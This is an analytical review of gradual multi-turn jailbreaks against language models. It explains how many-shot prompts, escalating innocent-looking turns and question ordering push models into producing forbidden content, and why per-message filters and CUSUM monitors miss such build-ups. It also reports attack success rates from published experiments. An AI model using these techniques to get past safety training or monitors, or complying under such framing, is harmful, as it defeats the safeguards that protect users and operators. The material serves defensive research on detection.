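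Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the original experiments in 1966. In one, they telephoned Californian housewives and asked a few questions about household products. Three days later they rang again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the cupboards in their homes. Women who had answered the first call were more than twice as likely to agree as women who received only the second request. In another experiment, they asked people to put a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front yards. Among people who had earlier been asked to display a small safe-driving sign, 76 per cent agreed, compared with 17 per cent of those asked only about the big one.

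The best-known explanation is self-perception. People notice that they agreed, conclude that they are the sort of person who helps with such things, and act accordingly the next time. Psychologists still disagree about how much this explains, and some later studies, such as those on charitable donations, found no significant effect.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two controls that bear on whether a model does anything similar. In the first, they flattened the conversation into a single user message, removing the markers that showed the assistant had written the earlier replies. If the model's compliance depended on consistency with its own earlier replies, this should have changed the results. But the probes' readings were nearly identical, and when the defended model wrote a fresh reply to the flattened text, it produced the forbidden content in four of the five cases.

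In the second control, the researchers kept the conversation but masked the earlier replies so that the final reply could not draw on them. In some conversations the harmful share then rose, which suggests that the model's own earlier words had helped make the final reply look benign. In others the masking had much less effect, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages were mainly what made the reply look benign. The flattening result suggests that when the earlier replies matter, their content matters more than who wrote them.

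Neither control settles the question. Flattening removes the label from a reply but keeps the assistant's style, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking more by style than by label, so the model might still treat the text as its own. A better test would have a person rewrite the earlier replies in a different voice with the same content. Husieva and Alvarez also found that flattening a conversation generally weakened the separation between harmful and harmless cases, so the boundaries between turns do have some effect on the activations. However, they measured how detectable the harm was, not whether the model complied.

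There is also evidence that models do not hold very firmly to what they have said. In Yao and colleagues' experiments with multiple-choice questions, chat models readily dropped a correct answer they had just given when the user suggested a wrong one. A strong tendency to stay consistent would have prevented this. A tendency to agree with the user fits both this result and a gradual jailbreak, in which the user never asks the model to reverse itself.

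The comparison with foot-in-the-door describes the behaviour well enough, since a larger request succeeds more often after a modest one. But the first request works differently in the two cases. It still influenced Freedman and Fraser's householders days later, while Crescendo stops working if the conversation history is missing. A householder also has to actually agree to the first request, whereas a developer can write a model's earlier replies for it.

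The large request also differs. The ugly sign was the same for both groups, and agreeing to a small request first gave no one new information about it. In a gradual jailbreak, the final request builds on the text of earlier turns and sometimes gets its whole meaning from them. For example, a request for "the fourth one" means nothing unless the tutor has already written the first three.

### Learning from examples in the context

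When the context contains three essays in the same format, the assistant learns from them what the fourth should look like. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context without any change to its parameters. For example, if a user types two English words with their French translations and then a third English word, the model will usually reply with the French for it.

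The same ability can work against safety training. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that fills a single prompt with an invented dialogue, in which an assistant complies with one forbidden request after another, and puts the real request at the end. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, but 256 worked consistently. The share of harmful replies kept rising as prompts grew to about 70,000 tokens, with no sign of a plateau.

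The effect grew in a regular way:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

The left-hand side measures how unlikely the model is to give the harmful reply, averaged over many requests, so a lower value means a more effective attack. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly examples lower it, and K sets the floor. With invented values of C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, one example would give a particular reply a probability of about 2 per cent, 16 examples about 37 per cent, and 256 examples about 78 per cent. As is characteristic of a power law, each further gain requires multiplying the number of examples.

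Anil and colleagues found curves of the same shape on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, and took this as evidence that the jailbreak works through ordinary in-context learning. They also examined a simplified mathematical model of induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and repeat what followed it. Two mechanisms in that model produced power laws, but the team did not test whether real models use either one.

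Safety training made a harmful reply less likely when the prompt had no examples, but it didn't reduce α, the rate at which added examples make such a reply more likely. An attacker needed a longer prompt but could still succeed. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples. If models use the same circuits to learn from harmful examples as from harmless ones, it may be difficult to remove this vulnerability without damaging their ability to learn from prompts.

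The power law only partly explains gradual framing. Every example in a many-shot prompt already breaks the rule, but gradual framing can use material that breaks no rule, such as the three old essays in the course packet. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, yet Crescendo usually needs fewer than ten turns, most of them innocent. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but counting examples would not have predicted Crescendo's success.

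In a more relevant side experiment by Anil and colleagues, the attack failed when the examples all concerned discrimination and the final request concerned deception. When the examples covered many topics other than deception, the attack worked about as well as it did with examples about deception. A model evidently has to infer something general, such as "this assistant answers everything", before the examples affect how it responds to a new topic. Three history essays might teach the tutor "I write complete essays in this format", which would apply to the canal essay without any general lesson about breaking rules. That would also explain how so few examples could be enough, though the many-shot experiments did not test it.

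Later work separates the effect of the history's content from that of its length. In one condition, Husieva and Alvarez put harmless filler turns before the bare request to match a real attack in depth and length. A harm direction learned from these padded requests was less consistent across layers than one learned from the real conversations, which also gave the best separation overall. Length alone therefore doesn't reproduce an attack's effect on the activations. It may still contribute to compliance, which this condition did not measure.

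### Do early instructions fade?

Length might also matter because the operator's instructions usually come at the start of the context, and each turn puts more text between them and the next reply. On this account, the assistant stops obeying the rule against writing coursework because the rule has become a tiny part of its context.

The mechanism behind this idea is attention, the operation through which each token draws on earlier ones. The model gives every earlier token a score s, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

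aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If all tokens had equal attention scores, a 50-token instruction would receive 10 per cent of the attention weight in a context of 500 tokens and 1 per cent in a context of 5,000. In practice scores differ, and training can teach a model to give instructions high ones. The instruction would keep its 10 per cent in the longer context if each of its tokens scored about 2.4 above the rest. Attention weights are also an imperfect guide to influence, because a model can take in the instruction early and carry its effect forward through later tokens. An instruction's influence can therefore weaken over a long conversation, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

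It is also hard to distinguish an operator's rule losing influence over a long context from the effect of framing. When an assistant breaks the rule at turn 20, the rule may have lost influence, or the earlier turns may have given the assistant reasons to think it doesn't apply. Models can also disobey operators in short contexts. The older models that Geng and colleagues tested often followed the user's formatting rule instead of the operator's when both were a few lines away.

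The fading of early instructions can't fully explain gradual jailbreaks. In Husieva and Alvarez's experiments, multi-turn attacks worked on the Llama and Qwen models, which had a system prompt telling them to avoid harmful content, and also on Gemma, which had no system prompt because its chat format had no place for one. Refusal training changes a model's parameters, which stay the same as a conversation grows. An operator's rule, such as the bookshop's ban on spoilers, is more exposed to fading than a trained refusal because the model knows the rule only from its context. Some researchers propose instead that the assistant's whole persona drifts over a long chat, which would affect both trained refusals and operator rules.

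### Tipping points

Gradual changes in the context can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) presents an attempt to calculate when this will happen. It derives a formula for how many steps of good output a single attention head, the smallest unit that computes attention weights, produces before it switches to bad output. The text the head generates joins its context and shifts the balance for the next step, so good output can be stable only temporarily.

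Their later version represents the context as an arrow A, desirable output as an arrow B, and undesirable output as an arrow D. The model's next output goes to whichever of B and D lines up better with A:

x = A · D − A · B

The output is desirable while x is negative and becomes undesirable when x reaches zero. Suppose the desirable output is a hint and the undesirable one is the essay itself, and x takes the values −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.1 and +0.2 over five turns. Although x rises at every turn, the first four replies are all hints and only the fifth is an essay. Tracking x would therefore have given a warning that reading the replies could not.

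Johnson and Huo's *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (February 2026) tested the formula on six small models from OpenAI, Meta and the research group EleutherAI, with four prompts each. It used only six phrases to define B and D, which left too much uncertainty to establish even the sign of the effect for many combinations of model and prompt. The statistical case rests instead on two of the prompts, about vaccines and a flat Earth, where the effect had the same sign in all six models. If the signs were random, the chance of such agreement would be about 3 per cent for each prompt.

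The journal *Patterns* published the study on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system*. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports that by then the test covered seven models and the formula was right in 18 of 19 cases. A companion paper, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), extends the mathematics from one unit to many layers and reports good agreement with GPT-2 without fitting any parameters to that model.

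The most relevant result for gradual framing is that the order of questions can change the answers. Johnson and Huo put the same questions, about vaccines, harm to people and self-harm, to the same AIs in two orders. According to Europa Press, every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other, so the context isn't simply a sum of its parts. Order can matter because each answer becomes part of the context for the next question. An early bad answer moves A towards D and makes another bad answer more likely, while an early good one does the reverse. Order matters in a similar way for the tutoring student. Asking for the canal essay first would probably produce a refusal, which would then be part of the context for everything that followed.

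The formula does not yet explain jailbreaks. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has no refusal training to overcome. The February paper's check on whole sentences counted off-topic and garbled text as undesirable, along with false and harmful statements, and very small models wander off topic even when nobody is attacking them. A model that refuses has at least one more process at work. Recognising harm and refusing it are separate, which suggests that a single balance between two arrows may be too simple.

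Someone also has to define B and D before the conversation starts. That is feasible for a claim such as "the Earth is flat", which is wrong in any context. It is much harder for the canal essay, because the lecturer's legitimate sample and the student's forbidden coursework could be identical.

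## Why filters that score one message miss the build-up

Several messages can be harmful together even if none is harmful alone. A filter that checks each message separately can therefore classify every one correctly and still let a jailbreak through.

### Evidence that only the pair carries

At the bookshop, where the assistant must not give away how a novel ends, suppose message A asks how many chapters a novel has and message B asks for a summary of chapter 31. Plenty of customers ask one or the other. Hardly any ask both, except those who want to find the last chapter and have it summarised. The figures here are invented:

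| The conversation contains | Innocent conversations | Hostile conversations | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Message B | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Both | 0.1% | 20% | 200 |

The likelihood ratio is the hostile share divided by the innocent share, and a ratio of 1 means no evidence either way. A filter that blocked every A would stop a fifth of both hostile and innocent conversations, which is no better than blocking at random. Blocking the pair would stop the same fifth of hostile conversations but only one innocent conversation in a thousand.

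A more capable message-level filter would do no better, because A really is equally common in both groups and 1 is the correct ratio for it. The evidence lies in how the messages go together. Every hostile customer who sends A also sends B, while only 0.5 per cent of the innocent customers who send A do so:

ratio(A and B) = ratio(A) × ratio(B given A) = 1 × (100% / 0.5%) = 200

B is therefore no evidence of hostility on its own, but strong evidence after A. Even then, if one conversation in 1,000 is hostile, the pair raises the probability of hostility to about 17 per cent, so most customers who send both messages are innocent.

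Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this kind of failure by three conditions:

y(S) = 1

max g(tᵢ) < τ

max G(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ

Here y(S) = 1 means that the conversation S as a whole breaks the policy. The function g scores each turn tᵢ alone, and no score reaches the threshold τ. The function G scores each turn together with the earlier ones, and at least one score reaches the threshold θ. Anyone who already knows which conversations were harmful can write a G that picks them out, so this last condition is meaningful in practice only if G also works on new conversations.

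Privacy researchers have long known that individually harmless facts can identify a person when combined. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents: two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together. The smallest example has three capabilities, one of which requires both of the others. The theorem isn't about chat filters, but the same reasoning applies to them, because finding each message safe doesn't guarantee that the whole conversation is safe. Scoring a single prompt also misses intent planted in a document that the assistant retrieves, as *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out.

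Ciphers are an extreme case, since a coded sentence means little without the key. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) tested a detector against attacks that spread word-substitution ciphers over several turns. They ran it once on the current message only and once on all the user's messages so far. With the earlier messages included, accuracy rose from 77.23 to 89.29 per cent, mostly because the false positive rate fell from 51.22 to 21.95 per cent. Some of the innocent conversations used harmful-sounding words for harmless purposes, which suggests that missing context can hurt honest users as well as help attackers.

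### Adding up the scores

Averaging a message-level filter's scores over the conversation doesn't catch a gradual build-up. A weighted average can't exceed the highest score in it, as Corll (2026) shows in *Peak + Accumulation*, so if no single message reaches the threshold, the average can't either. With a threshold of 0.7, four messages that each score 0.5 still average 0.5, however suspicious the repetition is.

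Corll's alternative starts from the highest score and adds a bonus that grows with the share of suspicious messages. The same four messages then score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. The formula also adds bonuses for variety, escalation and near-identical requests. It caught 90.8 per cent of 588 attack conversations and flagged 1.2 per cent of 10,066 innocent ones.

However, Corll had assembled nearly all of those attacks from sentences with suspicious phrasing, which is what the filter's patterns look for. On two other datasets, one of Crescendo-style attacks and one of social engineering, the formula caught nothing because the wording was innocuous and there were no scores to add up. Corll regards such attacks as outside the method's scope.

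Better scores would not necessarily solve this. Statisticians usually combine likelihood ratios by adding their logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. A and B each score log 1 = 0, so their sum is 0, but the correct score for the pair is log 200, or about 5.3. Adding message-level scores gives the right total only when the messages are independent within each group of conversations. Gradual framing doesn't meet that condition, because its later messages depend on the earlier ones.

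Someone who knew about the pair could give A and B one point each and raise an alarm at two. That would catch the pair, but also a customer who asked A twice. For some rules, no choice of points works. Suppose the shop sells two detective novels. In the first, the ending reveals what happens to the doctor, and the gardener leaves in chapter 2. In the second, the ending reveals what happens to the gardener, and the doctor leaves in chapter 2. A customer names a novel in one message and asks about a character in the next.

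| The customer is reading | "What becomes of the doctor?" | "What becomes of the gardener?" |
|---|---|---|
| The first novel | Spoiler | Allowed |
| The second novel | Allowed | Spoiler |

The filter gives each of the four messages a fixed score and raises an alarm when a conversation's total reaches h. To catch both spoilers, each of their totals must be at least h, so the four scores must add up to at least 2h. The other two conversations use the same four messages, and allowing both means each total must be below h, so the four scores must add up to less than 2h. No set of scores can meet both conditions. A filter that read the two messages together would need only the ending of each book to tell the spoilers from the other conversations.

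### CUSUM and the condition it needs

The best-known method for adding up weak evidence over time is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It grew out of quality control, where the task is to notice that a process has changed without raising too many false alarms. Applied to a conversation, the rule is:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), starting from G₀ = 0, with an alarm when Gᵢ ≥ h

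ℓᵢ is the log likelihood ratio of message i, which is positive if the message is more typical of attacks and negative if it is more typical of innocent use. G is the running total. Because it can't fall below zero, a long innocent opening doesn't earn an attacker credit to use up later.

CUSUM comes with a strong guarantee, which *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of this branch of statistics, sets out. Consider every rule whose false alarms are on average at least γ messages apart. Among these, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay in noticing a change. Lorden proved this in 1971 for the limit in which false alarms become very rare, and Moustakides proved it exactly in 1986. In Lorden's limit:

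delay ≈ log γ / I

Here, I is the average score per message after the attack begins. If false alarms are 10,000 messages apart, log γ is about 9.2, and CUSUM would need about six messages to catch an attack that averages 1.5 per message, but about 184 to catch one that averages 0.05. Crescendo usually takes fewer than ten turns, so an alarm after 184 messages would come far too late.

The guarantee requires scores to drift down in innocent conversations and up once an attack begins. True log likelihood ratios do this whenever attack messages differ statistically from innocent ones, and the size of the drift measures how much they differ. If each message in a gradual attack is, by itself, just like the messages innocent customers send, this difference, I, is zero and CUSUM has nothing to detect.

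An attacker doesn't have to match innocent messages perfectly to delay detection. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an adversary who knows how rare the detector's false alarms have to be and uses that to decide how close to stay to normal behaviour. The detection delay can then grow to the same order as the time between false alarms, instead of only with its logarithm, as it ordinarily would. The result assumes idealised streams of independent observations, and real attackers seldom know a detector's settings.

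The next table compares a blunt attack with a gradual one, using invented scores and an alarm threshold of 3. The last two columns show the gradual attack again, with each message scored in light of the earlier ones.

| Turn | Blunt: score | Blunt: total | Gradual: score | Gradual: total | Gradual with history: score | Gradual with history: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
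| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.2, alarm | −0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | – | – | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.4, alarm |
| 6 | – | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | – |

The blunt attack sets off the alarm at turn 4. When each message is scored on its own, the gradual attack ends with a running total of 0.2. Even if every later message scored 0.1, the total would need another 28 turns to reach the threshold of 3. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch the attack, but it would also flag innocent conversations that reach 0.2 by chance.

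The last two columns follow an extension of CUSUM that Lai published in 1998 for observations that depend on one another. Each score now compares how likely the message is after everything that came before it:

ℓᵢ = log [ P(mᵢ | m₁ … mᵢ₋₁, attack) / P(mᵢ | m₁ … mᵢ₋₁, innocent) ]

Under this rule, message B scores about 5.3 when it follows A. CUSUM keeps its guarantee for rare false alarms if these scores settle at a positive average during an attack and meet some technical conditions. But the scorer has to compute those probabilities from the earlier messages, so it is no longer a message-level filter.

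*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this kind. At each turn it derives a risk score from the internal activations of a model that has processed the whole conversation so far, and CUSUM adds up the scores. Another component simulates how the conversation might continue. On three benchmarks, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, and the detector flagged 6.6 to 8.0 per cent of innocent conversations. Five guard models that judged each turn separately flagged 11.5 to 23.8 per cent of innocent conversations, and their alarms came on average after the model had complied. Part of the difference may arise because the detector was trained on the same kinds of conversation it was tested on.

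### The August 2026 audit

In August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested CUSUM on separately scored turns in an audit titled *Breaking the Assumptions*. They ran six defences on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters to find which assumption each defence depended on.

Five of the defences work on a single prompt. Much of the evidence for them comes from attacks that attach a machine-optimised string to a request. The defences rely on the harmful part being fragile, confined to one place or statistically odd. One deletes text from the end of the prompt and checks what remains, and another flags text that a reference model finds improbable. Pratap and colleagues tried them on 100 jailbreak prompts in fluent English. The average attack success rate was 13.33 per cent with no defence and ranged from 10.66 to 16.00 per cent with the defences, so attacks succeeded slightly more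 often with some of them. The filter for improbable text flagged nothing in 3,000 trials.

The sixth defence was a conversation monitor. Pratap and colleagues ran 1,000 four-turn conversations on each model, with the forbidden goal split across the turns.

| Outcome | Conversations | With an alarm | Share with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak | 2,526 | 306 | 12.11% |
| No jailbreak | 3,474 | 523 | 15.1% |
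| All | 6,000 | 829 | 13.82% |

The monitor missed nearly nine in ten successful jailbreaks. The conversations it flagged were slightly less likely than average to end in a jailbreak, at 36.9 per cent compared with 42.1 per cent of all conversations. DeepSeek's R1 had refused all 100 single prompts, but 75.7 per cent of its four-turn conversations ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor flagged only 12.7 per cent of them. It flagged 26.8 per cent of the conversations with Google's Gemma 4, which attackers jailbroke far less often.

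Pratap and colleagues call 15.1 per cent the false positive rate, but it is the share of conversations without a successful jailbreak that still raised an alarm. They do not show that the users in those conversations were innocent, and some were probably attackers who failed. An alarm on a failed attack is correct, so the figure doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary customers.

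The monitor's design matters even more for interpreting the result. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' original monitor read the cumulative conversation after every step, and they reported a 93 per cent success rate on their own benchmark. Their paper did not specify a rule for accumulating evidence across steps. Pratap and colleagues chose CUSUM and supplied the per-turn scores themselves, half from a keyword scorer and half from a language model. The audit is therefore evidence against summing scores from separate turns, but it provides little evidence about monitors that judge the cumulative text directly.

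The audit also pools the two scorers' results. A keyword scorer misses anything phrased in unexpected words, so it could account for many of the misses. Pratap and colleagues say the most important follow-up is to report each scorer's results separately. They explain the misses by saying that the scores of individual turns had almost no upward drift. This fits the alarm counts and CUSUM theory, but they infer it mainly from those counts.

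*Conf-Guard* offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on drift. It takes any score and a set of past attacks, each labelled with the turn at which the jailbreak happened. It then sets the threshold to stop a chosen share of new attacks, such as 95 per cent, in time. The guarantee requires new attacks to come from the same mix as the past ones. When the researchers set the threshold using some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most but not all cases.

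This guarantee covers only attacks, so a system that halted every conversation at the start would satisfy it. If a score can't distinguish attack messages from innocent ones, a filter that uses it to stop 95 per cent of attacks will also stop about 95 per cent of comparable innocent conversations, replacing missed attacks with false alarms.

### When the reply is enough

Even if none of the user's messages looks harmful, a successful jailbreak usually ends with forbidden content in a reply, which an output filter checks. If that content is recognisable on its own, the filter can catch it without the earlier conversation. For example, a filter for spoilers could flag "In the last chapter, the doctor confesses" whatever messages came before it.

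A reply can reveal much more about whether an exchange is harmful than the prompt does. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 replies from seven open models to about 6,000 prompts. The label on the prompt (malicious or benign) matched the label on the reply (harmful or safe) in only 50.46 per cent of cases, mostly because models replied safely to prompts labelled malicious. An input filter that blocks every prompt labelled malicious therefore stops many exchanges that would have been harmless.

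Their best classifier scored 0.885 when given both the prompt and the reply, on a measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect. Given the prompt alone, it scored 0.052, barely above the 0.036 expected from guessing. The researchers had trained it on both prompts and replies, so a classifier trained only on prompts might do better. Their other four classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 without the reply. All of these exchanges were single-turn, so the results show what a reply adds to a prompt, but not whether it can make up for missing earlier turns.

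The *Conf-Guard* experiments used whole conversations and set each guard's threshold so that it halted 5 per cent of the innocent ones. WildGuard, which read each request and reply without the history, let a harmful reply through in 3.8 to 23.6 per cent of the AI-generated attack conversations. For attacks built on prompts written by human red-teamers, the figures were 34.9 and 62.9 per cent, depending on how readily the target model complied. A guard without the history can therefore stop many multi-turn jailbreaks, but its success varies greatly with the attack.

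Some filters read only the output. *ForeSight* (2026) includes instructions for a judge that sees the assistant's text without the user's prompt and labels borderline text harmful only if it "materially enables concrete harm". This suits content that is dangerous no matter who asked for it or why, such as working instructions for something harmful.

An output-only filter fails when the same reply would be acceptable after one conversation and forbidden after another. It must give both replies the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. The bookshop offers several examples:

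| Reply | Earlier text that decides what it means | What a filter would need to read |
|---|---|---|
| "In the last chapter, the doctor confesses" | None | The reply |
| "Yes" | "Is the gardener the murderer?" | The reply and the message before it |
| "Blue was in the greenhouse that night" | Ten turns earlier, the customer asked to call the murderer "Blue" | The whole conversation |
| A summary of chapter 31 | An earlier reply gave the number of chapters | The whole conversation, or the book |
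| One scene from the ending | Nine other chats, each about a different scene | All the linked conversations |

An exchange classifier can judge the "Yes" if its input includes the question. In other cases, even the whole conversation may not provide enough context. For example, the canal essay could be a lecturer's sample or a student's coursework.

Giving a filter more of the conversation can make it less accurate. Llama Guard 3, one of the guards in the *Conf-Guard* tests that can take earlier turns as input, did worse with them on five of the six datasets. On one, the share of attack conversations in which a harmful reply got through rose from 22.6 to 60.6 per cent. The model may handle long inputs badly, but the result also resembles Microsoft's Crescendo experiment, in which probes labelled less of the final reply harmful as the researchers restored more of the conversation. If a frame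 can lead a classifier to treat a reply as benign, as it did the model that wrote the reply, then a filter that reads only the reply has an advantage on content that is recognisably harmful on its own, because its input doesn't include the frame.

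## Experiments on how much the build-up adds

Gradual jailbreaks succeed more often than direct requests in most published tests, but this doesn't show by itself that framing works. A longer attack also puts more text in the context, gives the attacker more attempts, and lets the attacker read each reply before writing the next message.

Extra attempts alone can make a jailbreak much more likely to succeed, as with the student who keeps asking in fresh chats. To isolate the frame's effect, an experiment has to keep the amount of text, the number of attempts and the feedback the same while changing what the earlier turns contain.

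### Direct requests, repeated requests and build-up

Li and colleagues ran two experiments for their August 2026 review to test competing explanations of why multi-turn jailbreaks work. One is that a long conversation history weakens a model's refusals, whatever it contains. The other is that success depends on how the attacker organises the conversation.

The first experiment used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. A direct attack made each request once. A persistent attack repeated it after every refusal, slightly reworded, up to ten times. A gradual attack used Foot-in-the-Door, an existing automated method that starts with safe, related topics and works up to the request, also within ten turns. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and an attack succeeded if any reply scored 4 or more.

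| Approach | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Repeated request | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Gradual build-up | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Repetition raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points over a direct request, while build-up raised it by 39 to 62. This is good evidence that the number of turns alone doesn't explain the result. But repeated requests fill the context with refusals, which may make the next refusal more likely, so they aren't a neutral comparison. Refusals also tend to be short, so the two kinds of conversation could have the same number of turns but different word counts.

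The persistent attack also stayed within one conversation, whereas a real attacker could open ten fresh chats and ask directly in each. Li and colleagues didn't test this, but their direct success rates limit the possible results. If every request had the same 12 per cent chance of success on GPT-4o, about 72 per cent of requests would succeed in at least one of ten fresh chats. If the same 12 requests always succeeded and the other 88 never did, the figure would stay at 12 per cent. Build-up reached 71 per cent, near the top of that range. For Llama-3.3-70B the range is 5 to 40 per cent, and build-up reached 44. Since some requests are surely harder than others, build-up probably does beat an equal number of fresh attempts on both models, but the experiment can't show by how much.

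The second experiment varied the several preparatory questions that the attacker asked before each of 50 forbidden ones. The preparatory questions came from a collection that labels each question by how malicious it is. They either became steadily more malicious, stayed mild throughout, or covered the whole range of levels in random order. The number of turns was the same in each case.

| Target model | Rising | Mild throughout | Random order |
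|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |

Escalation clearly outperformed a series of mild questions on only two of the seven models. With Llama-3, it succeeded on 41 of the 50 questions, compared with 23 for the mild series, and with Gemma 2 it succeeded on 36, compared with 24. Chance could easily explain the difference on ChatGLM, which was 37 against 33. There was no difference on the two Vicuna models, but their success rates were so close to 100 per cent that there was little room for one.

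Mild questions were effective even without escalation. Li and colleagues report that the success rate for the mild series on Llama-3 rose 46 points to 46 per cent, so it must have started at zero. The mild series achieved more than half of what the escalating series did on that model.

That 46 per cent can't be attributed to length, because a series of mild questions might also build a frame, as the three old essays in the course packet do even though none is more objectionable than the others. To measure the effect of length, researchers would need to test how often a model complies after an equally long but irrelevant conversation. Husieva and Alvarez's test with filler turns did not measure this.

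The Vicuna results are the best evidence that order matters. With the same number of turns and the same range of questions, the success rate was more than 70 points higher when the questions ran from least to most malicious than when they came in random order. One possible reason is that a blatantly malicious question near the start draws a refusal, which then stays in the context. But on Mistral and Qwen2, order made little or no difference.

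Li and colleagues say only that the advantage is consistent with a contribution from organisation beyond the volume of context. The experiments show that the content and order of earlier turns can matter a great deal when the number of turns is fixed. They don't rule out an effect of length or show that requests must escalate for a frame to work.

### The same last message with and without its history

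A more direct way to measure the effect of the earlier messages is to remove them. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) had GPT-5 fill in templates to produce 1,500 five-message conversations, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. They sent each full conversation to seven models, then sent the fifth message alone in a new request.

The messages were fixed in advance, so nobody could adapt them to the model's replies. The last message also had the same wording in both conditions and got only one attempt in each. Feedback and extra attempts at the final request therefore can't explain the difference.

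| Target model | Illegal activities: last message alone | Illegal activities: with history | Offensive content: last message alone | Offensive content: with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
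| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For illegal activities, the conversation history raised the success rate by about 32 points on GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini and 15 on GPT-5, but by almost nothing on Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 2.5 Flash. For offensive content, it lowered the success rate by 8 points on GPT-4o and 11 on GPT-5 Mini. Earlier turns can evidently make a model either more or less cautious.

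The last message already gave a reason for asking, so part of the frame was present in both conditions. The experiment therefore measures only what the four earlier exchanges add to that message, and the total effect of framing could be larger. With offensive content, the last message alone succeeded 71 to 88 per cent of the time on the OpenAI models, which left little room for the earlier exchanges to raise the success rate.

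Kumarappan and Mujoo chose their templates after testing which ones worked, so the results describe five-message scripts at their most effective. Their experiment shows that the preceding conversation can greatly increase compliance, but without a condition that used an irrelevant history, it can't separate the effect of the conversation's meaning from the effect of its length. Li and colleagues' ordering test helps separate the two, because they kept the number of turns constant and still found large differences on some models.

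### Attempts, feedback and wording

Success rates are hard to compare across published attacks because most attacks have their own turn and retry limits, restart rules and judge. *MT-JailBench* rebuilds five multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts so that researchers can fix these conditions or change one part at a time. It tests each attack on 159 harmful tasks, first with the attack's original settings and up to 50 interactions with the target, then with up to ten interactions, at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

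Some attacks relied heavily on the larger allowance. With the smaller one, the success rate of X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and conduct the conversation, fell from 56.6 to 31.8 per cent on GPT-5. ActorBreaker, which can switch between different routes to the same goal, fell from 64.8 to 30.8 per cent on GPT-4o. Crescendo's success evidently doesn't depend on dozens of attempts, since its rate hardly changed on GPT-5 (24.1 and 24.8 per cent) and was slightly higher on GPT-4o with the smaller allowance.

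To measure how much each component of Crescendo mattered, the developers replaced them one by one with components from other attacks. Replacing the component that writes the messages reduced success the most. The components that reword a failed message, or decide whether to retry, start again or stop, made a moderate difference. The developers then combined the strongest components into a new attack, which outperformed both of the attacks it drew on in 19 of 21 models. This suggests that their estimates of each component's contribution were roughly right.

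The message-writing component, however, builds the frame, chooses the wording and, in the two strongest attacks, takes the model's latest reply into account. Its importance is therefore consistent with framing having an effect, but doesn't separate that effect from those of the component's other functions. All five attacks also unfold over several turns, so MT-JailBench compares ways of building up to a request but doesn't measure what happens without a build-up.

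Repeated runs of one good method can evidently work as well as many different methods. X-Teaming prepares a pool of different strategies, whereas Crescendo keeps one general strategy and produces a different conversation each time it runs. When the other components were the same, Crescendo's message writer reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and X-Teaming's caught up only as it worked through more of its pool. These results are another reason to report the number of runs.

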